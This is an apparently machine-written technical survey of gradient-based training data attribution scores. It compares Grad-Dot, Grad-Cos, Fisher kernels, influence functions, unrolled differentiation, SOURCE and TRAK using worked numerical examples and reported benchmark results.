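The dot product inside the path integral is the neural tangent kernel. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) explains that in very wide networks with suitable initial weights and learning rates, training moves the parameters so little that the gradients barely change and one fixed kernel describes the whole run.

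A single checkpoint would then provide the right output gradients for every step, but not the right residuals, which shrink as the network learns. In networks of practical width, the gradients change too. Guo and colleagues cite as evidence that these networks perform much better than their fixed-kernel counterparts.

Guo and colleagues also extend Domingos's formula to random batches, momentum and Adam. Their version describes the average output over random batches, with an error proportional to the step size. Momentum and Adam change the dot products as they do in the one-step formulas. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU.

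### Later steps change the effect of earlier ones

TracIn and the path kernel add up the changes each training example causes at the steps that use it. But changing the parameters also alters the gradients at all later steps, and these sums count the resulting effects toward the other training examples.

Take a model with one parameter θ that starts at 0. The loss on all the other training examples is θ², which has a curvature (second derivative) of 2. One further example has a gradient of −1 everywhere, so at a step size of 0.1 it pushes θ up by 0.1 at each of 50 steps. These pushes add up to 5. However, each step also follows the gradient of the other examples, 2θ, which multiplies the current θ by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Each push therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every later step, and the final value of θ is

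0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁴⁹) ≈ 0.5.

Without the example, θ would have stayed at 0, so the example's true effect is 0.5. The influence function gives the same value, 1/curvature. By the end of training, the first push has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.000002, and the last ten pushes account for 89% of the total.

Suppose the test loss falls by 1 for every unit that θ rises. TracIn then gives the example a score of 5 and the other examples a combined score of −4.5, because their steps lowered θ again. The scores add up to the actual fall of 0.5. But the other examples lowered θ only because this example had raised it, so removing the example would also remove the −4.5.

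The outcome depends on the curvature. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Curvature | Factor per later step | Plain sum of step sizes | True total | 1/curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 5 | 4.88 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 5 | 20.9 | −2 |

With little curvature, the pushes hardly fade, and the plain sum is nearly right. The influence function is 20 times too high because it assumes training has converged, which would take far more than 50 steps here. With negative curvature, later steps amplify the pushes, and the influence function has the wrong sign.

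The ranking of training examples wouldn't change if every direction in parameter space had the same factor, but in a real network the curvature differs greatly between directions. An example that pushes the parameters along the direction in the first row has about a tenth of the effect of one that pushes them equally hard along the direction in the second row, yet the plain sum gives both examples the same score.

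### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation keeps the factors for every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give example i a weight of 1 + ε throughout training and use the chain rule to differentiate the final parameters with respect to ε. Setting ε to −1 then estimates how much the test loss would rise without i:

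Σ_k (η_k/b) g_t(θ_T)ᵀ J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} g_i(θ_k), with J_k = I − η_k H_k.

The sum runs over the steps that used i, and H_k is the Hessian of the batch loss at step k. Each matrix J_k corresponds to the factor 0.8. TracIn omits these matrices and pairs each training gradient with the test gradient from the same step. Unrolling uses the test gradient of the final model because it estimates how the final loss would differ.

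The exact calculation requires the parameters from every training step. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the exact derivative for much larger models, including a language model with about two billion parameters.

The approximation by Bae and colleagues, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments. Within a segment, it treats the average Hessian H̄, the average training gradient ḡ and the average step size η as constant. It also ignores correlations between steps. The K steps of a segment then multiply any earlier change in the parameters by approximately exp(−ηKH̄). In a steep direction, this factor is close to 0 and little of the earlier change remains. In a flat direction, it is close to 1. Dividing by the number of training examples n, the effect of example i within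 the segment is

(1/n) (I − exp(−ηKH̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ.

SOURCE multiplies this by the factors of all later segments, adds up the results and takes the dot product with the final test gradient.

In a direction with curvature c, the formula multiplies the training gradient by (1 − e^(−ηKc))/c, apart from the division by n. When ηKc is large, this factor is close to 1/c, as in the influence function. When ηKc is small, it is close to ηK, the sum of the step sizes. For the first two rows of the table, the factor is 0.50 and 4.88, which matches the step-by-step calculation. Grad-Dot and the influence function are thus opposite limits of one formula. If the gradients and Hessian stay constant, Grad-Dot suits a run too short to have converged much in any direction, and the influence function suits a run that has converged in every direction.

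Bae and colleagues also found this pattern in real models. They trained networks on random halves of the data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The influence function predicted the results better than TracIn for networks trained close to convergence, but worse for networks trained for only three passes over partly corrupted data. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE did best in both settings.

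When training has several stages, SOURCE can also score an example from the first stage and account for how the second stage changed its effect, whereas the influence function has to treat both stages as one dataset. But the usual implementation of SOURCE replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature for common losses, so it can model later steps shrinking an effect but not amplifying it, as they do in the last row of the table. SOURCE also takes more computation, roughly one influence-function calculation per checkpoint.

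### What the last checkpoint can miss

An example that the model learned early can have a very short gradient by the end of training. Suppose the model gave an example's label a probability of 0.5 early in training and gives it 0.99 at the end. The residual has shrunk by a factor of 50. Suppose also that a second example has the same label, but the model still gives that label a probability of only 0.5. If the two feature vectors are equally long, last-layer Grad-Dot ranks the second example higher even when its feature cosine with the test example is only 3% of the first example's. Training on the first example may still account for most of what the model learned about the class.

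Grad-Cos removes the effect of the shrinking gradient length. In the one-weight example, it equals 1 at every checkpoint, while the dot product falls from 1 to 0.00003. But Grad-Cos can't recover a gradient direction that has changed since the example affected training, and it can't show whether the example had any effect. Both scores would be the same for an identical example the model had never trained on.

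Following the whole run doesn't always solve the problem either. In the one-weight model, removing the only training example would raise the test loss by 0.5, but unrolled differentiation predicts a rise of only 0.00015. It measures the effect of slightly changing how much the example counts in the training loss, and by step 50 the model would have learned the example almost equally well with or without that change. TracIn's sum over all the steps is 0.526, close to the true value, because it includes the early steps, when the loss fell.

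## How do both scores relate to the Fisher kernel?

The Fisher kernel is the inner product of two log-likelihood gradients, weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. If the model's loss is a negative log-likelihood, as cross-entropy is, replacing that matrix with the identity gives Grad-Dot, and dividing Grad-Dot by the product of the gradients' lengths gives Grad-Cos. Leaving the matrix out saves a great deal of computation, but it makes both scores depend on how the network's parameters are scaled.

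### Comparing examples through a model's gradients

The Fisher kernel comes from work on biological sequences. Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, wanted to classify DNA and proteins, whose sequences vary in length, with methods that need a similarity score for every pair of examples. They start from a generative model, which gives every possible sequence x a probability P(x | θ), and describe x by its Fisher score:

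U_x = ∇ log P(x | θ).

The Fisher score has one entry per parameter, however long the sequence is, and points in the direction that makes x more probable. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of these scores over sequences drawn from the model itself:

F = E[U_x U_xᵀ].

It measures how strongly a parameter change alters the model's distribution. For a small change δ, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and the new distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The direction that raises log P(x) fastest for a given change in the distribution is the natural gradient, F⁻¹U_x. Jaakkola and Haussler take the dot product of two natural gradients, with F as the measure of length, and (F⁻¹U_x)ᵀ F (F⁻¹U_y) simplifies to the Fisher kernel:

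K(x, y) = U_xᵀ F⁻¹ U_y.

In one experiment, they tried to recognise splice sites, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, among 9,350 DNA fragments of 25 letters. They chose the poorest generative model they could, one that gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4 at every position. A classifier that used this model's Fisher kernel still did better than two more sophisticated generative models on their own. The model's likelihood is the same for every fragment, so it can't distinguish them, but the gradient depends on which letter is at each position, so the kernel in effect counts the positions where two fragments agree.

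For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, so g_i = −U_i. The minus signs cancel in the Fisher kernel, which becomes g_tᵀ F⁻¹ g_i.

Jaakkola and Haussler dropped F for protein models with several thousand parameters, and *Deep Fishing* (2015), a paper on gradient features from image networks, describes the identity matrix as the usual substitute. Jaakkola and Haussler argued that F becomes immaterial as the amount of data grows. In a logistic regression trained on the Fisher scores, F acts like a prior on the classifier's weights, and enough labelled examples outweigh any prior. This argument doesn't apply to attribution, where the kernel value is itself the score. No classifier is trained on top of the kernel, so no later step corrects the score if some parameters have much larger gradients than others.

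### What the matrix does

Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 4 and 1. Gradient entries then typically have a magnitude of about 2 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The test gradient is (1, 1), and the training gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 2).

| Score | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 3 | 2 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.75 | 2 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.707 | 0.707 |
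| Fisher kernel, normalised | 0.447 | 0.894 |

Grad-Dot ranks the first training example higher because its gradient entry is 3 and the second example's is 2. The Fisher kernel reverses the order because it accounts for the typical size of each parameter's entries. An entry of 3 is one and a half times the typical size for the first parameter, while an entry of 2 is twice the typical size for the second. Grad-Cos gives both examples the same score.

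A natural gradient step on training example i, which moves the parameters by −η F⁻¹g_i, lowers the test loss by about η times the Fisher kernel value, just as a plain gradient step lowers it by about η times Grad-Dot. The normalised kernel ranks training examples by the fall in test loss per unit of change in the model's distribution, whereas Grad-Cos ranks them by the fall per unit of distance in parameter space.

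### Six scores

All the scores so far that compare two loss gradients at one checkpoint have the form g_tᵀ M⁻¹ g_i for some matrix M. Normalising divides this score by √(g_tᵀ M⁻¹ g_t) and √(g_iᵀ M⁻¹ g_i), which are the gradients' ordinary lengths if M is the identity.

| M | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
| Fisher matrix | Fisher kernel; TRAK, with compressed gradients | Normalised Fisher kernel |
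| Hessian | Influence function | Relative influence (cosine version) |

The last two rows are often nearly the same. For cross-entropy, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a term that multiplies each residual by the second derivatives of the corresponding logit. A linear classifier's logits have no second derivatives, so the two matrices are equal at any weights. The same holds for the last layer of a deep network if the layers below it are held fixed. The influence scores in the worked example (0.35 for A, −0.19 for B and −1.05 for C) are therefore also its Fisher kernel scores. For all the layers of a deep network together, the matrices are close if the residuals are small or average out, which tends to happen when the model fits the data well. Early in training they can differ a lot, and the Hessian can have negative curvature, which the Fisher matrix never has.

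This holds for the true Fisher matrix, which averages over the labels the model would predict for each training input. Many implementations instead use the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages g_i g_iᵀ using the labels in the dataset. *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension* (2018) uses it to compute Fisher kernels for eye movements. The empirical matrix is convenient because it requires only the gradients that attribution already computes. It approaches the true matrix when there is plenty of data and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels.

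A, B and C are far from that case. The model gives C's label a probability of 0.25, so C counts three times as much in the empirical matrix as in the true one. B counts a third as much, and A a ninth as much. With the empirical matrix, the scores are 0.49 for A, −0.93 for B and −1.18 for C. The order is the same, but B now looks nearly five times as harmful as with the true matrix.

### Fisher vectors in image search

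Hanawa and colleagues cite two papers for Grad-Cos, one by Charpiat and colleagues and the other by Perronnin, Liu and colleagues (2010), *Large-Scale Image Retrieval with Compressed Fisher Vectors*, on finding similar pictures in a large collection. The reason for normalising comes from a different 2010 paper, *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink). *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) explains it in full.

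These systems cut images into small patches and fit a generative model, a mixture of Gaussians, to patches from all kinds of images. An image's Fisher vector is the average Fisher score of its patches, multiplied by a square root of F⁻¹ so that the dot product of two images' Fisher vectors equals the Fisher kernel.

Now suppose that a fraction ω of an image's patches shows something specific to that image, and the rest is background that follows the general model u. The average Fisher score is then approximately

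ω ∇E_q[log u] + (1 − ω) ∇E_u[log u],

where q is the distribution of the specific patches. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood makes the last gradient about zero, so the background drops out. The fraction ω remains, but only as a factor in the length of the vector. If a church fills 40% of one photograph and 10% of another, the first Fisher vector is about four times as long as the second, although both point in the same direction. A search by dot product would then favour close-ups, and small objects would be hard to find. Dividing by the length removes ω.

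Sánchez and colleagues report that a linear classifier needed both this step and another, which replaces each entry of the vector with the square root of its absolute value and keeps the sign, to give competitive results. Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues (2012) found in *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* that the Fisher kernel was more accurate for image search, at every vector length, than the standard method of the time, which counts how often each of a fixed set of typical patches occurs. That comparison tested the whole representation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of normalising.

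The link to Grad-Cos is looser than a reader might infer from the citation. These Fisher vectors usually include the matrix, in a diagonal approximation, so their cosine belongs in the middle row of the table. The argument for normalizing also applies only to similarity. Normalizing helps an image search ignore how much of a picture a church fills, but it also discards gradient length, which matters when estimating a training example's effect.

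### Choosing a set of training examples

The training examples with the highest scores are often near-duplicates. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) choose a set of examples that together account for one or more predictions. They use sequential Bayesian quadrature, a method for estimating the average of an unknown function from its values at a few well-chosen points. The method starts from a prior belief that the function takes similar values at pairs of points with a high kernel value. The estimate's uncertainty then depends only on which points we choose.

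In their version, the average runs over the test examples, the points must come from the training set, and k is the Fisher kernel. Let z_i be the average kernel value between training example i and the test examples. For a chosen set S, let z_S be the list of these averages and K_S the matrix of kernel values within the set. The algorithm is greedy:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining training example, compute z_Sᵀ K_S⁻¹ z_S as if that example were in the set.
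3. Add the example that gives the largest value, and repeat until the set is as large as required.

A formula for block matrices updates the inverse after each addition, so the algorithm never has to invert K_S from scratch.

The quantity in step 2 is the part of the average test Fisher vector's squared length that a weighted sum of the chosen training examples' Fisher vectors can reproduce. In the two-parameter example, the test example's Fisher vector is (0.5, 1), with squared length 1.25, and the training examples' Fisher vectors are (1.5, 0) and (0, 2). The algorithm first picks (0, 2), which reproduces 1 of the 1.25. A copy of (0, 2) would add nothing, so the algorithm next picks (1.5, 0), which reproduces the remaining 0.25.

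Khanna and colleagues prove that a greedy set of at least (M/m) r ln(1/ε) examples achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the improvement from the best set of r examples. M and m are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on small subsets of the training data. For example, if M/m = 2, 60 greedily chosen examples achieve at least 95% of the improvement from the best 10. But two near-duplicates anywhere in the training set push m towards zero, which makes the bound very weak, even though the algorithm itself handles duplicates well.

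They also wrongly claim that the influence function is a special case of their method, with one test example, one pick and the identity in place of F. With one test example and one pick, the quantity in step 2 is k(i, t)² / k(i, i), which ranks training examples by their squared cosine with the test example. With the identity in place of F, this is squared Grad-Cos. Squaring also removes the sign, so in the worked example, C (−0.707) would rank above B (0.243) as an explanation of the same prediction.

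The claim relies on a proof that, at the minimum of the training loss, the Hessian consists of products of first derivatives. The proof sets the second derivatives to zero because the first derivatives are zero there, but this doesn't follow. For example, at θ = 0, θ² has a first derivative of 0 and a second derivative of 2. The influence function does have a sound connection to the *full* Fisher kernel when the Fisher matrix is close to the Hessian.

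The squared cosine also matters for interpreting the class tests, where the plain Fisher kernel had the lowest average of all fourteen scores. Hanawa and colleagues cite Khanna and colleagues for that score but rank by k(i, t) alone. The greedy rule that Khanna and colleagues proposed divides by k(i, i), which removes the advantage of long gradients, so the poor result is weak evidence about their method.

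They tested it on three tasks. For handwritten digits, they trained a small convolutional network that classified 98.89% of the test 4s and 9s correctly, making roughly 22 mistakes. They selected the 300 training images most responsible for these mistakes, removed the first 50, 100, 200 or all 300, and retrained. Test accuracy improved with up to 200 removals and declined at 300, whereas removing random images generally lowered it. The improvement is probably overstated, because they selected the images using mistakes from the same test set they used to measure accuracy.

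The second task was to find wrong labels among 4,137 training emails, some of them spam. Khanna and colleagues kept 500 emails with correct labels, flipped 20% of the other labels, and looked for the training emails responsible for errors on the 500. After the same number of inspections, their method had found more wrong labels than self-influence, and correcting them gave higher test accuracy. All methods trained on the 500 trusted emails, but self-influence did not use them to choose which emails to inspect. Their method's advantage may therefore come from the trusted labels rather than the Fisher kernel.

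In the third task, they chose small training subsets for logistic regression on two datasets. One contained 26,733 chemicals, and the other contained 581,012 records of tree cover, of which they used a random 20,000 for training. Models trained on the chosen subsets fitted the test data better than models trained on random subsets of the same size or on coresets, which are subsets built to approximate the likelihood of the full training set.

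Khanna and colleagues found that leaving out the Fisher matrix significantly affected performance, so they kept it. This is some evidence against replacing the Fisher matrix with the identity matrix, though they give no figures for the difference.

### Rescaling two layers

The main theoretical objection to Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos is that two networks that compute the same function can give different scores. For example, suppose two successive layers have a ReLU between them, and the first layer's weights and biases are multiplied by a positive number c while the second layer's weights are divided by c. Every prediction stays the same, because a ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged and the two factors cancel. But the gradients for the first layer's weights and biases are divided by c, and the gradients for the second layer's weights are multiplied by c.

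In the two-parameter example, suppose the first parameter is in the first layer and the second is in the second layer, and let c = 2. Then the test gradient changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2), and the training gradients change to (1.5, 0) and (0, 4).

| Score | (3, 0), before → after | (0, 2), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 3 → 0.75 | 2 → 8 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.707 → 0.243 | 0.707 → 0.970 |
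| Fisher kernel | 0.75 → 0.75 | 2 → 2 |

The Fisher kernel stays the same because its matrix changes too, from diagonal entries of 4 and 1 to entries of 1 and 4. Lecture slides from Inria give the general proof in a few lines. If J is the matrix that converts old gradients into new ones, g becomes Jg and F becomes JFJᵀ, so

(Jg_t)ᵀ (JFJᵀ)⁻¹ (Jg_i) = g_tᵀ F⁻¹ g_i.

This works for any invertible and differentiable change of parameters. Rescaling the layers also leaves the influence function unchanged, because the Hessian changes in the same way when the new parameters are linear in the old ones. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients would make their similarity measure invariant, but they use ordinary gradients.

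The objection matters more for some uses of the score than for others. If Grad-Dot is used to predict the effect of one training step, it should change under the rescaling, because plain gradient descent isn't invariant either. After the rescaling, a small step on the second training example lowers the test loss four times as much as before, as Grad-Dot predicts. But the change is a defect if the score is used to measure which examples the trained function treats alike, because the balance between layers is an accident of how the network was initialised and trained. Computing a separate cosine for each layer removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but rescaling each hidden unit by a different factor still changes the cosines.

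### The difficulty of inverting the matrix

The exact Fisher kernel can rarely be used. *Approximate Fisher Kernels of non-iid Image Models for Image Categorization* (2015) notes that computing the Fisher matrix is intractable for many models, and for a neural network it is as large as the Hessian. The matrix also usually has no inverse. One reason is the rescaling that motivates the Fisher kernel. Changing c moves the parameters without changing any prediction, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction. The worked example avoided this problem only by using the difference between the two weight rows, because adding the same numbers to both rows leaves the probabilities unchanged.

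The empirical matrix misses even more directions, because it is a sum of n outer products and so covers at most n. For GPT2-small and the 232,585 blocks of text mentioned earlier, that is less than 0.2% of the 124 million dimensions. A pseudo-inverse, which ignores the missing directions, doesn't help. With it, if no training gradient is a linear combination of the others, each training example scores exactly n with itself and zero with every other, however similar they are.

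A common remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity to F before inverting it. But the identity doesn't change with the parameters, so the damped score is no longer exactly invariant, and a large λ gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot. In the two-parameter example, (0, 2) ranks first when λ is below 5, and (3, 0) does when λ is above 5.

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the matrix smaller instead. It takes the log-odds of the labelled class, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the output and computes the gradient of that output for every example. It then multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses it to a vector φ with a few thousand entries. Random projections roughly preserve dot products: with 4,096 entries, the typical error in a cosine near zero is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The score of training example i is

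(1 − p_i) φ_tᵀ (Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ)⁻¹ φ_i,

where the sum runs over the training set. TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data to reduce noise.

The factor 1 − p_i turns the training example's output gradient into its loss gradient, apart from the sign. TRAK therefore pairs a training loss gradient with a test output gradient, as representer values do. TRAK's matrix is close to a Fisher matrix. With two classes, weighting each term by p_j(1 − p_j) and dividing the sum by n would give the true Fisher matrix of the compressed gradients. TRAK omits these weights, so examples the model is sure about count as much as uncertain ones.

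Compression makes the matrix small enough to invert. If φ has far fewer entries than there are training examples, compression also keeps each example from matching only itself. However, TRAK doesn't have the Fisher kernel's exact invariance. If c is large, the second layer's gradients dominate the random projection, and the inverse matrix can't restore the first-layer information lost in the projection.

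## How well do the scores predict further training and data removal?

Grad-Dot predicts the early part of further training fairly well for small networks on tabular data, and Grad-Cos usually does somewhat worse. Neither score reliably predicts the effect of removing one example and retraining a neural network from scratch. Removing hundreds of top-scoring examples changes a prediction a lot, but removing examples found by a simple similarity search often changes it about as much.

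### Three targets

Researchers have tested the scores against three different targets.

| Target | Procedure | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train the finished model a little longer, with and without one example | Difference in test loss |
| Removal of top examples | Remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain from scratch | Fall in the probability of the original prediction |
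| Random subsets | Retrain on many random parts of the training set | Correlation between predicted and actual outputs |

Training a finished model further without an example can give a different result from retraining without it, because the finished model has already learned the example. If a fact appears in only one training example, a model retrained without that example never learns the fact, but a finished model that trains a little longer without the example may hardly forget the fact. Wei and colleagues point out that this difference disappears when the training loss is strictly convex, because both procedures then end at the same minimum.

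### Deriving Grad-Dot from further training

Wei and colleagues propose further training as the reference for people who have only the final model. Such people can't go back and measure how much an example contributed, but they can measure how sensitive the model is to it. They make two copies of the finished model and continue training one on the full training set and the other on everything except example i. The effect of i on test example t is then the average, over many random seeds, of

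(loss on t after further training without i) − (loss on t after further training on everything).

A positive value means i helps. The copy trained on all the examples is necessary because most networks have not fully converged, so further training would change the test loss even if no example were missing. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of the order of the training examples.

Grad-Dot follows from a simplified model of this procedure. Let R be the sum of the training losses and d the change in the parameters. Near the finished model, R is roughly its current value plus ∇R · d. Adding a penalty that keeps the change small gives the problem

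minimise ∇R · d + (λ/2)‖d‖²,

whose solution is d = −∇R/λ. Without example i, the gradient of the training loss is ∇R − g_i, so the solution is d = −(∇R − g_i)/λ. The two copies therefore differ by g_i/λ, and their test losses differ by about

(1/λ) g_t · g_i.

This is Grad-Dot times the constant 1/λ, which acts like a step size because a weaker penalty lets the parameters move further. The derivation doesn't divide by the gradients' lengths, so it doesn't support Grad-Cos.

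If the expansion includes its second-order term, g_i/λ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹ g_i, where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss. This is the damped influence function. The argument doesn't require a convex loss or a converged model, but if the model hasn't converged, the second-order version has an extra term that existing methods leave out. This term replaces g_i with approximately the gradient that example i would have after further training on the full dataset.

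A model with two parameters shows why Grad-Dot gets worse with further training. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 2 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, the step size is 0.1, and the model has converged. The test gradient is (1, 1). Training example P has the gradient (1, 0) and Q has (0, 1), and neither gradient changes during training. Grad-Dot gives both examples a score of 1, while the influence function gives P 0.5 and Q 10. The table shows the actual effect of leaving out each example and, as a measure of agreement, the cosine between the two effects and the two scores.

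| Steps | Effect of P | Effect of Q | Agreement with Grad-Dot | Agreement with influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 6.34 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The model soon settles at a new minimum along the steep direction and the effect of P stops growing, while the effect of Q keeps growing for hundreds of steps along the flat direction.

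### How long the prediction lasts

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods on six datasets. Four were tables of data on concrete strength, energy efficiency, credit (FICO) and personal income (Folktables). For each table, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They also trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs and fine-tuned the language model BERT on SST-2, which contains sentences labelled by sentiment.

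They left out 100 training examples, one at a time, for each tabular dataset, and 50 each for CIFAR-10 and SST-2. They repeated every run with 100 random seeds, at a tenth of the original learning rate. For BERT, measuring the effects of 50 sentences required 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes each, or roughly 1,000 GPU hours. To remove an example, they subtracted a small multiple of its loss from every batch's loss, which spread the removal evenly over the training steps. They used cosine similarity to measure agreement, as in the two-parameter example.

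Grad-Dot's scores were initially among those that agreed best with the effects of further training, but the agreement fell as training continued. The agreement fell at different speeds on different datasets. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may fall faster for models further from convergence, whose parameters change more. Grad-Dot generally did better than Grad-Cos, as expected from the derivation.

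The more direct approximations of the influence function didn't get worse with more training and sometimes improved, but they never agreed with further training as closely as Grad-Dot did at its best. The influence function becomes exact in the two-parameter example because the loss is quadratic and the Hessian is known, but neither is true of these networks. DataInf, a faster approximation of the influence function, behaved much like Grad-Dot. The cosine between their scores was typically above 0.95, so DataInf's correction for curvature seems to have been small. TRAK, restricted to the one available model, gave poor predictions.

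Good agreement at the very beginning is easy to achieve. If both copies are trained on the same batches, one step of plain gradient descent separates them by a multiple of g_i, so Grad-Dot only has to predict how the test loss responds to that small change. How quickly the agreement declines is more informative, because it shows how soon curvature and later steps matter.

Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data. The measured effects were roughly symmetric on the credit and income data, with some large positive and some large negative values. On CIFAR-10, many more of the large effects were positive than negative, and Grad-Cos scores were distributed more like this than Grad-Dot scores were. On SST-2, almost all the effects were close to zero, and the same two training sentences had the largest effects for nearly every test sentence.

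Wei and colleagues haven't settled on what causes the drop, but the training procedure may contribute. They randomly cropped and flipped the CIFAR-10 photographs during training, so the model didn't follow the gradients of the original images. They trained BERT with AdamW, which can produce a different ranking of examples from plain gradient descent. But further training on the tables gave broadly similar results with Adam and plain gradient descent, so the optimiser alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

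On the concrete and energy datasets, the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the effects measured by leave-one-out retraining from scratch. These were small networks trained on small tables, so the failure can't be due to the size of modern models. A score can therefore describe how a finished model responds to more training without predicting how the model would have turned out without the example.

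### Removing the top-scoring examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested removal in 2021 with BERT classifiers on SST-2 and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For MNLI, they used 10,000 randomly chosen training pairs. For each of 50 random test examples, they removed the 50 or 500 top-scoring training examples, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted class fell. They computed all gradient-based scores from only the last linear layer.

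| Score used for removal | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Representer values | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
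| Nearest neighbours | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |

The nearest neighbours are the training examples whose feature vectors have the smallest Euclidean distance to that of the test example.

Removing 500 examples selected by any of the scores had a far larger effect than removing 500 at random. On SST-2, the results for the different scores were too close to rank with confidence, because the results of random removal had a standard deviation of about 0.02. On MNLI, removal by Grad-Dot had the largest effect, much larger than removal by Grad-Cos, which is consistent with the role of gradient length in training.

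With only 50 MNLI examples removed, neither Grad-Dot nor Grad-Cos did better than random removal, while removing the nearest neighbours lowered the probability by 0.102. A score that does well on large removals may therefore fail to identify the few examples that matter most.

Random removal is also a weak baseline. The top-scoring examples probably tend to have the predicted label, and removing 500 examples of one class would make that class less likely even if they were chosen at random. A comparison with removing random examples of the same class would show how much of the fall comes from choosing particular examples.

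In the last layer, the influence function ranked training examples much as Grad-Dot did, and relative influence ranked them much as Grad-Cos did, which helps explain why many of the results are similar. The Hessian therefore had little effect on the rankings in that layer, but normalisation had a large effect. Without normalisation, the same high-loss training examples tended to dominate the rankings for different test examples.

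Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for the cause of a known type of mistake, in which models trained on MNLI often assume that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For each test pair where the model had wrongly predicted that one sentence follows from the other, they measured the word overlap in the ten highest-scoring training pairs. The average overlap was 0.56 with Grad-Cos and 0.57 with nearest neighbours, but only 0.44 with Grad-Dot and 0.40 for random pairs. Grad-Cos was better than Grad-Dot at finding examples of the misleading pattern, although removing 500 examples had a larger effect when they were selected with Grad-Dot. Like the plausibility tests that favour Grad-Cos, however, word overlap doesn't measure how the training pairs affected the model.

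### The linear datamodelling score

Removing the top examples tests only one end of a ranking. The linear datamodelling score also tests the middle and the bottom, by checking whether the scores predict how a model's output varies with its training data. For one test example, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the test example.
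3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. A higher sum predicts a lower test loss.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models.

The result is 1 if the scores predict the order perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. Researchers usually average it over many test examples. Deng and colleagues, who credit the measure to the paper that introduced TRAK, use 50 subsets, each containing half of the training set.

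The examples A, B and C from the first section show how the measure works. Take the three subsets of two examples each:

| Subset | Sum of Grad-Dot | Sum of Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.225 | 1.137 |
| A and C | −0.275 | 0.187 |
| B and C | −0.250 | −0.464 |

Both scores predict the lowest test loss for the model trained on A and B, but they rank the other two models in opposite orders. If retraining gave the lowest loss with A and B and the highest with B and C, Grad-Cos would have a linear datamodelling score of 1 and Grad-Dot would have 0.5.

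The measure assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. It depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order, because one very large score can dominate a sum. Dividing by the gradients' lengths can therefore raise or lower the result.

### Results for both scores

Deng and colleagues tested the methods against both leave-one-out retraining and retraining on random subsets. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, all the methods did better than chance on both tests. Most versions of the influence function did best, and TRAK did about as well when it averaged over 10 or 50 models.

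For a small neural network on the same digits, no method predicted the effect of leaving out one example. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos predicted the results for random subsets better than chance, but TRAK with 50 models predicted them best. On three larger models, only TRAK with several models achieved more than trivial linear datamodelling scores. The larger models were a ResNet-9 that distinguished cats from dogs, a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Music Transformer, which generates piano music.

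TRAK's accuracy required a lot of computation. On the ResNet-9, TRAK took 37 seconds with one model and 1,549 seconds with 50, compared with 227 seconds for Grad-Dot. Using 50 models also meant training them first.

*ARIA* (2026) reports results for Music Transformer, with 5,000 training segments and 178 test pieces. The last column shows how similar the training segments' scores are for different test pieces, measured by average absolute correlation.

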